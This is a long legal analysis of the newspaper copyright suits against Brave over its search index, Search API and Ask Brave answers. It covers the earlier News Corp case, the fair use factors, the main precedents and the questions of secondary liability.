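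Rijo (2026), in *Brave Search queries gain 56% in a year to 2.7bn a month*, reports that Brave's advertising revenue also grew, to 2.85 times its previous level, as companies such as Amazon and Booking.com bought ads. Brave did not disclose the dollar amount, so outsiders cannot compare advertising revenue with API sales. But Brave could easily cite the increase against any claim that selling articles to AI companies explains its growth.

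Brave's statements about the API are no more precise. In a post of 24 February 2026, Brave said the API had seen "exponential growth". It has separately reported that more than 200,000 developers signed up through the release of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Many of them may pay nothing, since each plan includes $5 of free credit a month, enough for 1,000 searches. Brave's accounts would show how much the API earns and how much of that comes from the five companies the newspapers name.

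## Brave's response and its earlier lawsuit against News Corp

Brave did not immediately respond to requests for comment when the newspapers sued, according to Bot Mutiny. Coverage up to early December does not appear to include any later statement about the suits from Brave or its chief executive, Brendan Eich, or any mention of a responding court filing by Brave.

Brave claimed in July 2023 that it does what every search engine does, in response to a journalist's questions about its Search API. Novaknown presents this claim as part of Brave's case, but Brave made it more than three years before the Times sued. The fullest public account of Brave's legal position comes from its dispute with News Corp. Brave may well repeat those arguments in New York, but it would have to adapt them because both its products and the accusations have changed.

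### From a warning letter to a settlement

On 27 February 2025, News Corp sent Eich a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Brave stop using its articles. According to Brave's 2025 complaint, News Corp also demanded that Brave pay for past use and disclose which AI companies had obtained the articles through the Search API, what limits Brave set on the extra snippets, and how many people had seen AI summaries containing News Corp's text. It gave Brave 14 days to agree. News Corp also mentioned its lawsuit against Perplexity, in which it was seeking statutory damages, and Brave took this as a threat to claim "potentially billions of dollars".

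Brave sued 13 days later, on 12 March, in federal court in San Francisco. It asked the judge to declare that it had not infringed News Corp's copyrights, that News Corp was misusing those copyrights, and that Brave had not breached the terms of service on News Corp's websites. A company can seek this kind of ruling, called a declaratory judgment, before the other side sues, and suing first let Brave choose the court. Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025) described the suit as an attempt to forestall one by News Corp.

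Brave allegedly removed News Corp's sites from its search results at about the same time. News Corp calls the removal temporary and says Brave was trying to limit the damages it might owe. That is plausible, but a company that simply wanted to comply with the letter would also remove the sites.

The removal slightly weakens one of Brave's arguments. Brave had told the court that indexing News Corp's websites was something "all search engine operators must do to exist", yet it seems to have managed without them. Still, its search engine might not survive losing every publisher that objected. There is no report that Brave removed the Times's sites after the Times asked it to stop using its articles.

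In June 2025 Brave and News Corp agreed to dismiss Brave's claims without prejudice, so Brave could bring them again. Each side paid its own costs. The case "had barely gotten anywhere", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025). Charles R. Breyer, the judge listed in Law360's *Brave Software, Inc. v. News Corporation* (2025), therefore never decided whether Brave's copying was lawful.

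News Corp says it agreed to the dismissal so the companies could negotiate a "market-based agreement". It says it thought they had reached one, but that Brave walked away and sued again without notice on 19 May 2026. News Corp is inconsistent about how long the talks lasted, giving more than a year in one passage and nearly a year in another. The new suit came about 11 months after the dismissal.

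In the new suit, Brave sought an order that its indexing and summaries were fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026). News Corp's answer shows that Brave also repeated its claims about misuse and terms of service.

On 21 July 2026, the News Corp subsidiaries behind The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post filed counterclaims against Brave, accusing it of "flagrant theft", as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. One count covered the copies Brave made to build its API products, and the other covered the text it delivered to API customers. The counterclaims were narrower than the New York suits, which also cover the paywall blocker and Brave's advertising. But News Corp asked for the destruction of any index that Brave could not show to be free of News Corp articles.

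On 2 December 2026, News Corp and Brave asked the court to end the case, which closed the next day, according to 久遠 (2026), *ニューズ・コープとBrave、AI向け記事収集めぐる著作権訴訟を取り下げ*, in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation. The companies have not disclosed whether the settlement includes money or a licence. Their spokespeople had not commented when the settlement became public, according to *新闻集团与Brave达成AI新闻抓取版权和解* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

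A licence would fit News Corp's account of the earlier talks. But Brave may have wanted to avoid fighting three publishing groups at once, and it could have offered to keep News Corp's sites out of its index instead of paying for them.

### Selling "output" instead of articles

In July 2023, Pujol answered questions from Alex Ivanovs of the website Stack Diary, who was writing about Brave's sale of copyrighted text for AI training. Pujol said customers buy rights to the API's output, "not rights to content, copyrighted or not", and argued that Brave was entitled to charge for the output and attach terms to it.

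This argument has some merit, because Brave decides which pages answer a query and in what order, and that work has value apart from the articles. Under American copyright law, a company that compiles other people's writing can own rights in an original selection and arrangement, but it gains no rights in the writing itself. Brave can therefore sell its ranking and restrict what customers do with it.

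However, an API response contains both the ranking and the text, and Brave still needs a legal basis for copying the text. Similarly, a clipping service that photocopied Chicago Tribune articles would need a right to make the copies, even if it truthfully told customers that it charged only for choosing the articles.

In reply, News Corp contrasted the API with a traditional search engine, which links readers to the publisher. Brave's argument is reasonable for links and very short excerpts. It is much weaker for the nearly complete story in the Times's test, where Brave would have to rely on fair use.

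The statement could still help either side in New York. Brave could use it as a partial answer to the accusation that it acts as a "fence", since Brave was not pretending to own or license the articles. The newspapers could cite it as evidence that Brave knew by July 2023 that it was delivering other people's copyrighted text, which would help them argue that any infringement was wilful.

### Copyright misuse

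Copyright misuse is a defence against owners who use a copyright to control something it does not cover. In a leading 1990 case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its licence barred customers from developing competing software. An owner who misuses a copyright cannot enforce it until the misuse and its effects have ended.

Brave accused News Corp of using its copyrights to prevent fair use or to charge for it. The accusation adds little to Brave's fair use defence. If Brave's copying is fair use, Brave wins the copyright claims without having to prove misuse. If it is not, News Corp was entitled to object and ask for payment.

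Brave also argued that News Corp had demanded payment for "News Corp content" in general, including material that copyright does not protect. News articles contain a lot of such material because copyright does not cover facts. Brave's argument does not depend on fair use, but its complaint weakens the argument by quoting the demand, which sought payment for past use of "News Corp's copyrighted content". Even if the letter was carelessly worded elsewhere, it was very different from a licence that forbids competition.

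In its answer, News Corp denied the accusation without arguing the point in detail. It also said it had never objected to lawful search engines and had never refused to license its articles, "even to Brave".

In New York, Brave could raise copyright misuse as a defense to the three copyright counts. The federal appeals court that covers New York has not clearly adopted the doctrine, although trial judges there have considered it. Brave would also need evidence of the Times and the Daily News publishers' own conduct, since News Corp's letter is not evidence of it. Their complaints rely on lists of registered works, which makes it harder for Brave to argue that they are claiming rights over everything on their websites.

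### Terms of service

News Corp's letter accused Brave of violating its websites' terms of service, which prohibit scraping. Brave said it had never agreed to those terms, either by clicking a button to accept them ("click-wrap") or by using a site where they were posted ("browse-wrap"). It also said the terms were take-it-or-leave-it contracts that violated public policy.

Brave also relied on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims protecting essentially the same rights. Contract claims arise under state law, and Brave argued that a claim about copying articles was really a copyright claim, even if News Corp based it on a contract.

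News Corp denied all this but did not counterclaim for breach of contract. It may have thought such a claim was weak or that copyright offered larger damages.

The preemption argument has support in New York, where the federal appeals court rejected a similar claim in 2022. Genius, a song lyrics website, had said Google breached its terms by copying lyrics into search results. Brave's argument that it never agreed to the terms is weaker, at least for anything it did after receiving the letter. Courts have sometimes found that a company accepted a website's terms when it knew about them and kept using the site.

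Published accounts of the New York complaints list no contract claim, but Brave could still raise preemption against the unjust enrichment count, which also arises under state law. The newspapers say this count does not depend on copying, apparently to avoid preemption.

### The safe harbour for search tools

In its 2025 complaint, Brave wrote that Congress had given search engines a "safe harbor" from copyright liability in the DMCA. Brave mentioned this only as background and did not ask the court to apply it. News Corp did not discuss the safe harbor in its answer. Brave could still plead it as a defence in New York.

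The protection, in section 512(d) of the Copyright Act, lets qualifying search services avoid damages for linking users to pages that contain infringing material. To qualify, a service must either not know about the infringement or act quickly once it learns of it, and it must remove the link after receiving a proper notice. It loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

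Suppose someone pastes the Tribune's bus-fare story into a forum and Brave Search links to the forum. If Brave removed the link promptly after the Tribune complained, the safe harbour could protect it from damages for linking.

The newspapers mainly object to the copies in the Brave Index and to the text that Brave sends to customers. Brave does not need protection for linking to a story on the Tribune's own site, because that page contains no infringing material. The safe harbour would probably cover only a small part of the dispute, if any. It limits liability for copyright infringement, so it would not help Brave with the fourth count, which alleges circumvention under another section of the same Act.

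### Would a loss leave search to Google and Microsoft?

Brave told the California court that News Corp's view of the law would prevent new search engines from starting and could eliminate existing ones. It said Google, Microsoft and Brave were the only American companies that had built search technology at scale. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take results from Microsoft's Bing, as Judge Amit Mehta noted in August 2024 when he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. Brave said its own technology had taken more than ten years to build.

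Brave extended the argument to AI, saying that smaller AI companies would struggle to compete without an independent supplier of current information. A chatbot company without a search engine has to get that information from another company, and Google and Microsoft sell chatbots of their own. Brave cited a 2023 news report that Microsoft had ordered rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data.

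News Corp called this a "strawman", saying it accepted ordinary search engines that show short excerpts. It objected to Brave selling article text to AI companies that could buy it from the publisher, and cited its own agreements with OpenAI and Meta as examples of such purchases. On this view, Brave could keep its search engine even if it lost the case.

If Brave lost, the harm to competition would depend largely on the remedy. A limit on the length of API excerpts would probably leave Brave Search intact, although it would make the API less useful to AI companies. An order to destroy the index could force Brave out of search, at least until it built another.

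Even if News Corp is right about excerpts, Brave also has a fair point that requiring every search supplier to buy licences before serving AI companies might strengthen the companies that already dominate search. Google could afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers much more easily than Brave could. But the publishers could reply that Brave's size does not entitle it to free material, and copyright law has no exception for small infringers.

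In New York, Brave could use the competition argument to support a fair use defence, but the argument is not a separate defence. It might matter more if the newspapers won and asked for an injunction, because the judge would then have to consider the public interest.

### How the California case could affect New York

If the California case had continued, Judge Jon S. Tigar might have decided whether selling search results to AI companies is fair use. His ruling would not have bound the New York court, but a judge there facing the same question about the same products would probably have read it closely. The parties settled before any such ruling, and a dismissal with prejudice does not show that either side was right.

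The settlement also removes the best reason for a stay, a court order pausing a case. Without it, Brave could have asked the New York court to wait for Tigar's decision, which might have saved both sides some expense. Brave could now ask the court to wait for a ruling in the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, but that request would be harder to justify because a decision about how those companies used articles might not resolve the questions about Brave's index and API.

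Brave may still ask to move the New York suits to California. Federal law allows a transfer for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. Brave is headquartered in San Francisco and told the court there in 2025 that it had developed the disputed technology in that district. Its engineers would be important witnesses.

A transfer seems possible but not especially likely. The Times and the Daily News are New York newspapers, and judges usually give weight to a plaintiff's choice of court. Brave's potential argument that one court should handle all the disputes over its index is also much weaker now that the News Corp case is no longer open.

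Brave's statements in the California case may matter more than anything the court did. Its 2025 complaint lists Cohere, Mistral and Perplexity among the companies "coming to Brave" for its Search API. These are three of the five AI companies the New York newspapers name as customers. A court filing is better evidence than a marketing page, and the newspapers can generally use Brave's earlier statements against it. The complaint does not show what those companies did with the text.

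Brave also told the court that its 300-character limit applied to the extra snippets sold for AI use, and that its search results did not provide the full text of any webpage. Snippets that short could not have produced the Times's test result. Both accounts could be right if the Times tested LLM Context, which Brave launched 11 months after filing the complaint, but then Brave's 2025 defence of short excerpts would not apply to the product that returned the Times's story. If the Times tested the older snippets, Brave probably misdescribed its limits.

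The newspapers may also ask for the settlement terms during discovery. If Brave paid a licence fee, the amount would suggest what access to a publisher's articles is worth to a company in its position. Federal evidence rules restrict the use of settlements to prove that a claim is valid or how much it is worth, so the newspapers might obtain the agreement but be unable to show it to a jury.

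## Whether Brave's copying is fair use

Fair use is Brave's main answer to the claim of direct copyright infringement. Courts apply it case by case. Brave stores newspaper articles to run a search engine, writes Ask Brave answers from them, and sells their text through the Search API. Its defence looks strong for ordinary search, uncertain for Ask Brave, and weak for long excerpts sold through the API.

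The court can reach a different result for each activity. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court wrote that "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another".

### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. Purpose: what the defendant used the work for, and whether the use was commercial.
2. Nature of the work: whether it is mainly factual or creative, and whether the owner had published it.
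3. Amount: how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. Market effect: whether the use harms the market for the work or its value.

The purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original usually matter most. Judges call a use "transformative" when it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. A transformative use is less likely to replace the original, so the two factors often favor the same side.

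Because fair use is a defence, Brave has to prove it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, confirmed in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) that this burden includes the copying's effect on the market for the original work. The newspapers don't have to calculate their losses to defeat the defence, although evidence of losses would help them.

### Brave's case, factor by factor

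In its 2025 complaint against News Corp, Brave argued that all four fair use factors favoured it. It said its purpose was to run a search engine, which newspapers do not do. It made the same argument about its API, saying that a chatbot using the API can "step into the shoes of a Brave search engine user".

One factor in fair use is the nature of the copied work, and Brave said news articles are "heavily factual". Anyone may report that a bus ride will cost $2.75, but the Chicago Tribune owns the wording of its story about the fare. News Corp (2026) replied that journalists make creative choices about what to emphasise, how to open a story and how to organise it. The Second Circuit rejected the broad version of Brave's argument in 2015, writing that the factual nature of news reports does not let others freely copy and redistribute them. This factor will probably make little difference.

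Brave said that it copied only as much as a search engine needs and that each snippet, capped at 300 characters, averaged less than 1% of the source. That percentage seems low for news articles. A 300-character snippet is less than 1% of a page only if the page has more than 30,000 characters, or about 5,000 words. Brave may have averaged over much longer pages, or its typical snippet may be much shorter than 300 characters. For the 1,295-word story in the Times's test, one 300-character snippet would be about 4% of the text, and five would be about 19%.

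On market effect, Brave said its results name and link to their sources, and so send publishers visitors who might subscribe or see advertisements. News Corp accepted that snippets on some search engines can bring publishers such visitors. But it called the API's output "a direct substitute for licensing from the publisher", because AI companies receive the text itself.

### The main precedents

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is Brave's best precedent. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without the authors' permission so that people could search them. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one page in ten, and showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries, where a snippet might be all a reader wanted. Researchers working for the authors spent weeks running searches and never recovered more than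 16% of a book. The Second Circuit held that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is the newspapers' best precedent. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and charged business customers $500 a month to search the transcripts and watch unlimited matching clips of up to ten minutes each. The Second Circuit found the service somewhat transformative because it helped customers find what they needed, but rejected fair use because TVEyes made nearly all of Fox's programming available and took revenue that Fox could have earned by licensing clips.

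The facts of *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) are even closer to Brave's. Meltwater searched online news for its customers' chosen keywords and sent them a link to each matching article, up to 300 characters from its start, and a shorter passage around the keyword. The excerpts contained between 4.5% and 61% of each article in the case. Meltwater argued that it was a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote found that it was selling a news clipping service. Its customers clicked through to the articles less than 0.1% of the time, and its competitors paid the Associated Press for similar rights.

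*Warhol* concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The Supreme Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. Warhol's new artistic style did not outweigh this shared purpose. The Court did not rule on the other three factors.

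After *Warhol*, a lot depends on how specifically the judge describes Brave's purpose. Running a search engine sounds very different from publishing a newspaper, but the judge could also describe the purpose as selling news text to AI companies, which the newspapers do themselves.

The rulings in *Warhol*, *Google* and *TVEyes* bind the New York court. *Meltwater* came from the same trial court, but one trial judge does not have to follow another. The parties in that case settled, so the Second Circuit never reviewed it.

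### Storing pages for search

*Google* gives Brave good support for storing complete pages. A search engine can find a word deep in an article only if it has copied that part, and the Second Circuit accepted that Google needed to copy whole books for the same reason. The court also held that Google's profit motive did not defeat fair use, so Brave's search advertising should not defeat it either.

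A Nevada trial judge reached a similar result in *Field v. Google* (2006), which concerned the copies of web pages that Google stored and let users open. He relied partly on how easily site owners could opt out with a standard tag. The newspapers could distinguish *Field* because they cannot easily leave Brave's index while staying in Google's. The ruling also does not bind the New York court.

News Corp's acceptance of ordinary search engines does not bind the New York newspapers, whose direct infringement claim covers the stored copies too.

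Brave's use of the same index for search and for the API is a bigger problem. *TVEyes* does not settle whether a defence for one would cover the other, because Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. A judge could therefore find that Brave may store an article for search but not reuse the copy for the API. Brave's engineers would have to explain how much of each page ordinary search needs. If Brave keeps some of the text only so the API can extract longer excerpts, the search defence would not cover that text.

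### Ask Brave answers and lost visits

Brave needs no fair use defence for some Ask Brave answers. If somebody asks about the new bus fare and the answer gives the price in different words, the answer repeats only a fact from the Tribune, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

The Second Circuit discussed a similar example in *Google*. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find the year in a snippet and no longer need the book. The author may lose a sale, but the student has taken only a historical fact. By the same reasoning, the Tribune may lose a visit when a reader learns the fare from Ask Brave, but it cannot count every such loss as harm from copyright infringement.

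These losses could still be large. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported on the Google searches of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1%. The difference is only a rough measure of the summaries' effect, because Google tends to show them for questions that people can answer without opening a page. Brave's users may also behave differently from Google's. Still, given these figures, Brave can't easily assume that a link in an AI answer brings publishers many visitors.

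The Chicago Tribune (2025) also made the substitution argument in its earlier complaint against Perplexity, which said the company repackages articles as answers that are often "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, summaries, or abridgements". The complaint also cited Perplexity's boast that users could "Skip the links", according to MediaPost's *'Chicago Tribune' Sues Perplexity For Alleged Copyright Infringement*.

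Fair use matters when an answer copies the newspaper's wording or closely follows how a story presents its material. Courts are still working out when a summary goes that far. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is handling the New York litigation against OpenAI, let authors pursue a claim over AI-written summaries of their books. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Hussain and Gordils, 2025) explains that he contrasted these with news summaries that differed from the original articles in style, length and sentence structure. Stein expressly left fair use undecided.

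In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, let a group of publishers pursue claims over news summaries written by AI from Cohere, an alleged customer of Brave. She ruled only that the summaries could plausibly infringe. The two decisions suggest that Brave cannot defend every summary by arguing that news is factual, and that the newspapers will need to compare individual answers with their articles.

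In a 2025 report on generative AI, the US Copyright Office considered grounding less likely to be transformative when the system produces summaries or shortened versions of the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than just links. The report does not bind courts, but it fits *Warhol* well, since someone may read a full summary for the same reason they would read the article.

Brave's defence is therefore reasonable for a short answer that links to several sources, but weak for one like the 1,200-word reproduction in the newspapers' test. The market harm will look more serious if Ask Brave often produces long copies. In its own case, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A similarly low rate for Ask Brave would help Brave argue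 that long copies are rare failures, but it would not cover the text Brave deliberately sends to API customers.

### Selling text through the API

Like TVEyes, Brave charges API customers to search a large store of other people's material and delivers the passages that match their queries. In the Times's test, the API returned almost an entire article, which Google's blocked pages and fixed snippets would have prevented. Because the API picks different passages for different questions, even a customer who gets short excerpts might be able to assemble most of a story from several queries.

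Brave's best response is that its customers use the excerpts differently from how TVEyes's customers used the clips. TVEyes's customers watched them, whereas an AI company's software reads the excerpts and may write an answer that contains only facts. Brave could cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a California-based appeals court let a game maker copy Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. The copying gave the game maker access to material that copyright did not protect. Brave could say that its customers similarly copy an article to get the facts in it.

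That argument has two problems. Accolade copied the software for its own research and did not sell the copies, but Brave sells the text. The Second Circuit has also rejected a defense that relied on customers' purposes. In *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998), a company let subscribers listen to distant radio stations by telephone, and said the subscribers used the service for purposes such as checking that advertisements had aired. The court looked at what the company itself did, which was retransmit the broadcasts unchanged. On that reasoning, the judge would look first at Brave's delivery of the article text, whatever the AI company did with it afterwards.

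Brave also argued that publishers might license articles for training but could not offer what its API does, because they do not search the whole web. This argument supports charging for the search, but it does not explain why the API's responses must include long excerpts, since customers could buy the full text from publishers.

Brave has a much better defence for short snippets. Fifty words and a link help a customer decide whether a page is relevant, much as Google's snippets did. Five excerpts from one article would be harder to defend, because the court in *Meltwater* rejected fair use for excerpts that sometimes made up a smaller share of the article. Brave has changed the length of its excerpts over time, so the judge might have to distinguish between versions of the API.

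### Rulings on AI training

Some of Brave's customers may have used the text to train models as well as to ground answers. Whether Brave would be liable for that training is a separate question, but the cases about training are the most recent in which courts have applied the four fair use factors to AI.

In *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (February 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative". Two California rulings from June 2025 had supported that view. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of market harm, although he thought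 training without permission would often be unlawful. As of July 2026, nobody had appealed his fair use ruling and a trial on other issues was scheduled, according to Contreras's *AI Copyright* (2026).

Neither ruling helps Brave much with the API. Both judges treated training as transformative because the models learned from the books to produce something different. Neither case was about delivering the books to users, whereas the API delivers the original text. Alsup's ruling could also hurt Brave if Brave obtained subscriber-only articles improperly, but a company whose crawler receives a page from the newspaper's server is in a much better position than one that downloads pirated books.

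The only appeals court to rule on AI training so far decided against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a competing search tool on summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose.

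ROSS had a better case than Brave in one respect, because its tool showed customers only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never the Westlaw summaries. But ROSS also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some Westlaw customers, while Brave does not publish a newspaper, which helps its case. The newspapers can reply that Brave competes with their licensing business.

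Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group representing copyright owners, presented the ruling as a warning to AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance, which supports broader access to writing, called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The ruling does not bind the New York court, and ROSS ordinarily has until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

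In *ASTM v. UpCodes* in April 2026, the Third Circuit found that UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards when it republished them verbatim, because governments had written them into their building codes and the standards body had failed to prove market harm. The lack of proof was the deciding factor, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Brave could cite the case to argue that copying a complete text can be fair use. But UpCodes was telling people what the law required, and a newspaper article has no comparable legal force.

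### The OpenAI newspaper litigation

The case most likely to influence the Brave suits is the one the Times, the Daily News publishers and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Stein had not ruled on the summary judgment motions by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The news organisations suing OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training and grounding both serve the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers. They also say that the defendants copied whole articles and that copyright does not require owners to opt out, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The US government has supported the defendants on training, telling the judge that training should not expose developers to broad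 liability, as Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. That position does not necessarily extend to a company that sells the articles' text.

The news organisations also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). This closely resembles the accusation against Brave. If Stein decides whether that sale was fair use, his reasoning could matter more to Brave than anything he says about training. But it would not bind another judge, and Stein might resolve the case without deciding that question.

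The parties there also disagree about "market dilution", the theory that AI-written material could flood a market and reduce demand for human work even when it copies nothing directly. Rijo reports that several outside briefs oppose the theory. The newspapers suing Brave don't need it, because they say Brave delivers their actual articles to companies that might otherwise pay for them.

### What AI companies pay for news

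Published prices suggest that licences can be valuable. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. In May 2024 the Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That total includes credits for using OpenAI's products, so it may overstate the cash News Corp receives.

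Other publishers have sold similar rights. News Corp lists OpenAI's agreements with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times, Meta's with Reuters, and Google's with the Associated Press. Mistral, allegedly a Brave customer, agreed in January 2025 to license Agence France-Presse stories for its chatbot's answers.

These deals undermine Brave's suggestion that publishers license articles only for training. The Amazon agreement covers training, but it also lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts of Times articles in products such as Alexa. An AI company can do much the same with text from Brave.

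The prices don't measure how much money Brave has cost anyone. At Brave's public API price, $20 million would buy 4 billion searches. Many of those searches would return nothing from the Times, and Amazon's licence covers uses that Brave cannot authorise. Large AI companies may also pay far more than smaller ones such as Cohere or Mistral could afford.

Brave can point out that both agreements came after it launched the API in May 2023, so its cheaper product did not stop OpenAI or Amazon from buying licences. The newspapers can reasonably reply that neither company is on their list of Brave customers. They can also rely on the legal test, under which courts consider what would happen to the market if many companies behaved as Brave did. If every search company could sell full articles for a fraction of a cent, AI companies would have much less reason to license current news, though they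 might still pay for archives or for protection from lawsuits.

### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

Brave could object that counting lost licence fees as market harm is circular. A newspaper loses a fee only if Brave or its customers needed a licence, and they needed one only if the copying was not fair use. If courts counted every fee an owner would have liked to charge, the market factor would always favour the owner.

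The Second Circuit dealt with this objection in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), after an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court said it would count lost licensing fees only in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central agency, so Texaco could easily have paid. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court ruled for a publisher that had reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It added that owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses merely by offering to license them.

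Under these rulings, the objection is convincing for ordinary search. Publishers do not normally charge search engines to list their pages, and most want to appear in the results. A newspaper could not show that it had lost a market just by announcing a fee for being searchable.

Courts disagree about whether to count lost fees for training licences. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to. But in the *ROSS* case, the trial judge considered the effect on a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative artificial intelligence*. The growing number of licensing deals makes it easier to argue that such a market exists. The deals alone do not prove that the law required buyers to pay, though, because some may have signed mainly to avoid being sued.

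The objection is weakest for long excerpts sold through the API. Long before chatbots existed, businesses paid for news text through clipping services and databases such as Dow Jones's Factiva. The Associated Press relied on that kind of market in *Meltwater*. AI companies are new customers, but selling them article text is a natural extension of publishers' existing business.

Lost subscriptions provide a measure of market harm that isn't circular. If a reader cancels because an AI product regularly supplies the newspaper's own articles, the newspaper has lost a sale in its main market. The newspapers would still have to connect that loss to copied wording, since people also cancel because of price or because they only wanted the facts. For licensing, the most useful evidence would be a record showing that an AI company dropped talks with a newspaper because it could get the articles from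 Brave.

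## Who is responsible when users and AI companies copy

Even if some of the copying was not fair use, the newspapers must show that Brave is responsible for it. Suppose an AI company's software searches for the new bus fare through the Search API. Brave sends back most of the Tribune's story, the AI company feeds it to a model, and a reader sees part of it in the answer. Brave, the AI company and the reader might each say that somebody else made the copy. With Ask Brave, there is no AI company between Brave and the reader.

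Brave could be liable under copyright law in three ways. A company is directly liable if it makes or distributes a copy itself, even if it didn't know the copying was unlawful. It is contributorily liable if it intends other people to use its service to infringe. It is vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that courts have applied vicarious liability to the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians gave infringing performances. The owner doesn't have to know about the particular performance to be liable.

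Contributory and vicarious liability are both called secondary liability, because they make a company answer for someone else's infringement.

### Who makes the copy

The leading New York case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its computers instead of on a box at home, and television companies sued it for making the recordings. The Second Circuit held that the customer made each copy, because the customer chose the programme and gave the command, which Cablevision's system carried out automatically. Under this "volitional conduct" rule, a company is directly liable only if its own conduct caused the copying, and owning the machine that makes the copy is not enough.

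The rule does not protect a company from liability for copies that no user requested. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit found volitional conduct where a music service fetched album art that users had not specifically requested. In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), the court revived a claim against a website that might have made extra copies of photographs without its users asking. Brave's crawler copies the bus-fare story before any customer asks about it, so Brave almost certainly makes the copies in the Brave Index.

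The text that Brave sends from its index is harder to classify. Brave could compare an API call to pressing Cablevision's record button. The comparison works fairly well if the customer searches the Tribune's site for the story's exact headline. It works less well if the customer asks an ordinary question about the fare. Cablevision's customers chose which programme to record, but here Brave's software chooses the Tribune's story and the passages to send.

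The Second Circuit also contrasted Cablevision's recording service with video on demand, for which Cablevision itself selected each programme. Brave falls between the two because it designs the software that selects the pages but does not choose each page itself.

The newspapers could also cite *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), which the Times lost. Freelance writers sued because the Times and other publishers had put the writers' articles into the Nexis database without permission. Subscribers searched the database and retrieved articles individually, much as Brave's customers do. The Supreme Court held that the database company had itself reproduced and distributed the articles. The Court did not discuss volitional conduct, which limits the case's value.

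Brave runs both the search and the language model behind an Ask Brave answer. A reader who types "give me the full text of this story" has arguably requested the copy. But if a reader asks only for the new fare reported in a Tribune story and the model reproduces 1,200 words of the article, Brave would struggle to blame the reader.

### The dispute with Perplexity

Judge Preska may decide how the rule applies to AI answers in the Times and Chicago Tribune suits against Perplexity. On 27 February 2026 Perplexity asked her to dismiss several claims. It said any infringing answers came from users' queries, not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026).

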